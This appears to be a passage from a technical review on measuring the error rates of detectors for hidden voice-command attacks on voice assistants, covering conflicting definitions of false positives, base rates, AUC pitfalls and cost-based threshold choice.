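"False positive" has opposite meanings in this literature. Xia and colleagues use it for a harmless command that the detector flags. In the MicGuard paper, Liu and colleagues count harmless recordings as the positives, as do Zhang and colleagues, so a false positive is an attack that the system accepts. MicGuard's average false positive rate of 0.113% across attack positions is therefore a miss rate. Its false alarm rate, which the paper calls false rejection, was 0.90% in a separate test. Comparing rates across papers requires checking how each one defines the term.

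Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, so it depends on the mix of recordings. About 91% of MicGuard's test samples were attacks, so a useless program that flagged every sample would score 91%. MicGuard scored 99.37%, but in a service where nearly all the audio is harmless, its accuracy would be close to 99.1%, which is 100% minus its false alarm rate.

A detector with a high AUC can still fail at the thresholds people want to use. Suppose 0.5% of harmless recordings contain a loud beacon and score higher than every attack, while the rest score lower than every attack. The AUC is 99.5%, but any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below 0.5% misses every attack. A paper should therefore report the miss rate at a few low false alarm rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, separately for each device.

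No independent group appears to have tested several of these detectors on the same recordings, and the comparisons in the papers are mostly checklists. Xia and colleagues compare ten defences, including their own, by whether each needs extra hardware and whether an attacker can evade it. Liu and colleagues compare eight by the hardware and data they need and the attacks they cover. An operator can use these tables to rule out a detector that needs a microphone array, but not to find out which of the remaining detectors makes the fewest mistakes.

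Comparing two detectors on the same recordings takes more recordings than one might expect, because only those on which the detectors disagree show which is better. Suppose one detector misses two attacks out of 200 and another misses six, with one attack missed by both. They disagree on six recordings, of which the first detector catches five and the second catches one. Six tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time, so the difference between two misses and six may be due to chance.

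### When attacks are rare

Most test sets contain as many attacks as harmless recordings, or more. In ordinary use, attacks must be very rare, and this changes what an alarm means. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $m$ the miss rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)a}$$

The table uses a detector that catches 98% of attacks.

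| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms, if 2% of harmless inputs set it off | Real alarms, if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

NormDetect's equal error rate of 2.23% is close to the middle column. At that setting, a service that received a million commands, 100 of them attacks, would catch about 98 of the attacks and raise about 22,300 false alarms. A reviewer would have to check about 230 alarms to find one attack, and would probably stop paying attention well before finding it.

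Nobody knows what share of real-world voice commands are attacks, so an operator should assume that almost every alarm is false. It should therefore choose a response that does little harm to a legitimate user, such as asking for a tap on the screen rather than suspending the customer's account.

A second detector can reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an energy check flags 2% of harmless recordings and a comparison with the speech band flags 5% of those, only 0.1% set off both. The tester has to measure the 5% on recordings that the energy check has flagged. A privacy jammer would set off both detectors, so multiplying their separate false alarm rates could give a combined rate that is far too low. Requiring both alarms also raises the miss rate, because an attack gets through if either detector misses it.

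False alarms also cluster by location. An average rate of 1% could mean occasional false alarms for every customer, or constant ones for the one customer in a hundred whose office loudspeakers emit a 20 kHz tone. These cases need different remedies, so the results should include the rate at each location.

### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and lets more attacks through. The best setting depends on what each error costs. For $N$ commands, the expected cost is

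$$N\bigl[(1-\pi)\,a\,C_a + \pi\,m\,C_m\bigr]$$

where $C_a$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ the cost of a missed attack. The equal error rate is the right setting only by coincidence, for example when half of the inputs are attacks, both errors cost the same and the score curves are symmetrical.

This invented example uses an energy check and assumes one attack in 10,000 commands. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the annoyance of a tap on the screen. A missed attack counts as 10,000 units if it opens the front door and 10 if it asks for the weather. Total harm is calculated over 10,000 commands.

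| Threshold above quiet level | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost for door commands | Cost for weather requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dB | 5% | 1% | 600 | 500 |
| 10 dB | 1% | 4% | 500 | 100 |
| 20 dB | 0.1% | 20% | 2,010 | 12 |
| no check | 0% | 100% | 10,000 | 10 |

The door needs the 10 dB threshold, but weather requests work better with no check, so a single threshold for the whole assistant would be wrong for at least one of them. A program can compute the score once and compare it with a different threshold for each kind of action.

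The share of attacks is a guess, so it helps to repeat the calculation with other values. If attacks on the door were a hundred times rarer, the 20 dB threshold would give the lowest loss, at 30 units compared with 104 for the 10 dB threshold. If the best threshold stays the same over a wide range of guesses, the operator doesn't need a precise estimate.

These calculations need separate error rates for each recorder, because no threshold helps an energy check on a device that removes the high band.

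Attackers can also try again. If the detector misses 20% of hidden commands and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes three attempts has a 49% chance of getting at least one command through and a 99% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A lock can limit repeated attempts by refusing voice commands for ten minutes after an alarm, but a false alarm then inconveniences the owner more than a tap would, because the lock refuses the owner's commands too.

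The operator can easily measure the false alarm rate by running the detector on normal traffic without acting on its results, storing only the scores. If 150 users each give 20 commands a day, this produces 3,000 scores daily, but the test needs to run for several weeks to include different places and habits. Measuring the miss rate still requires staged attacks. After choosing the threshold from one set of recordings, the tester should fix it and measure both error rates on a new set, because a threshold nearly always looks better on the recordings used to choose it.
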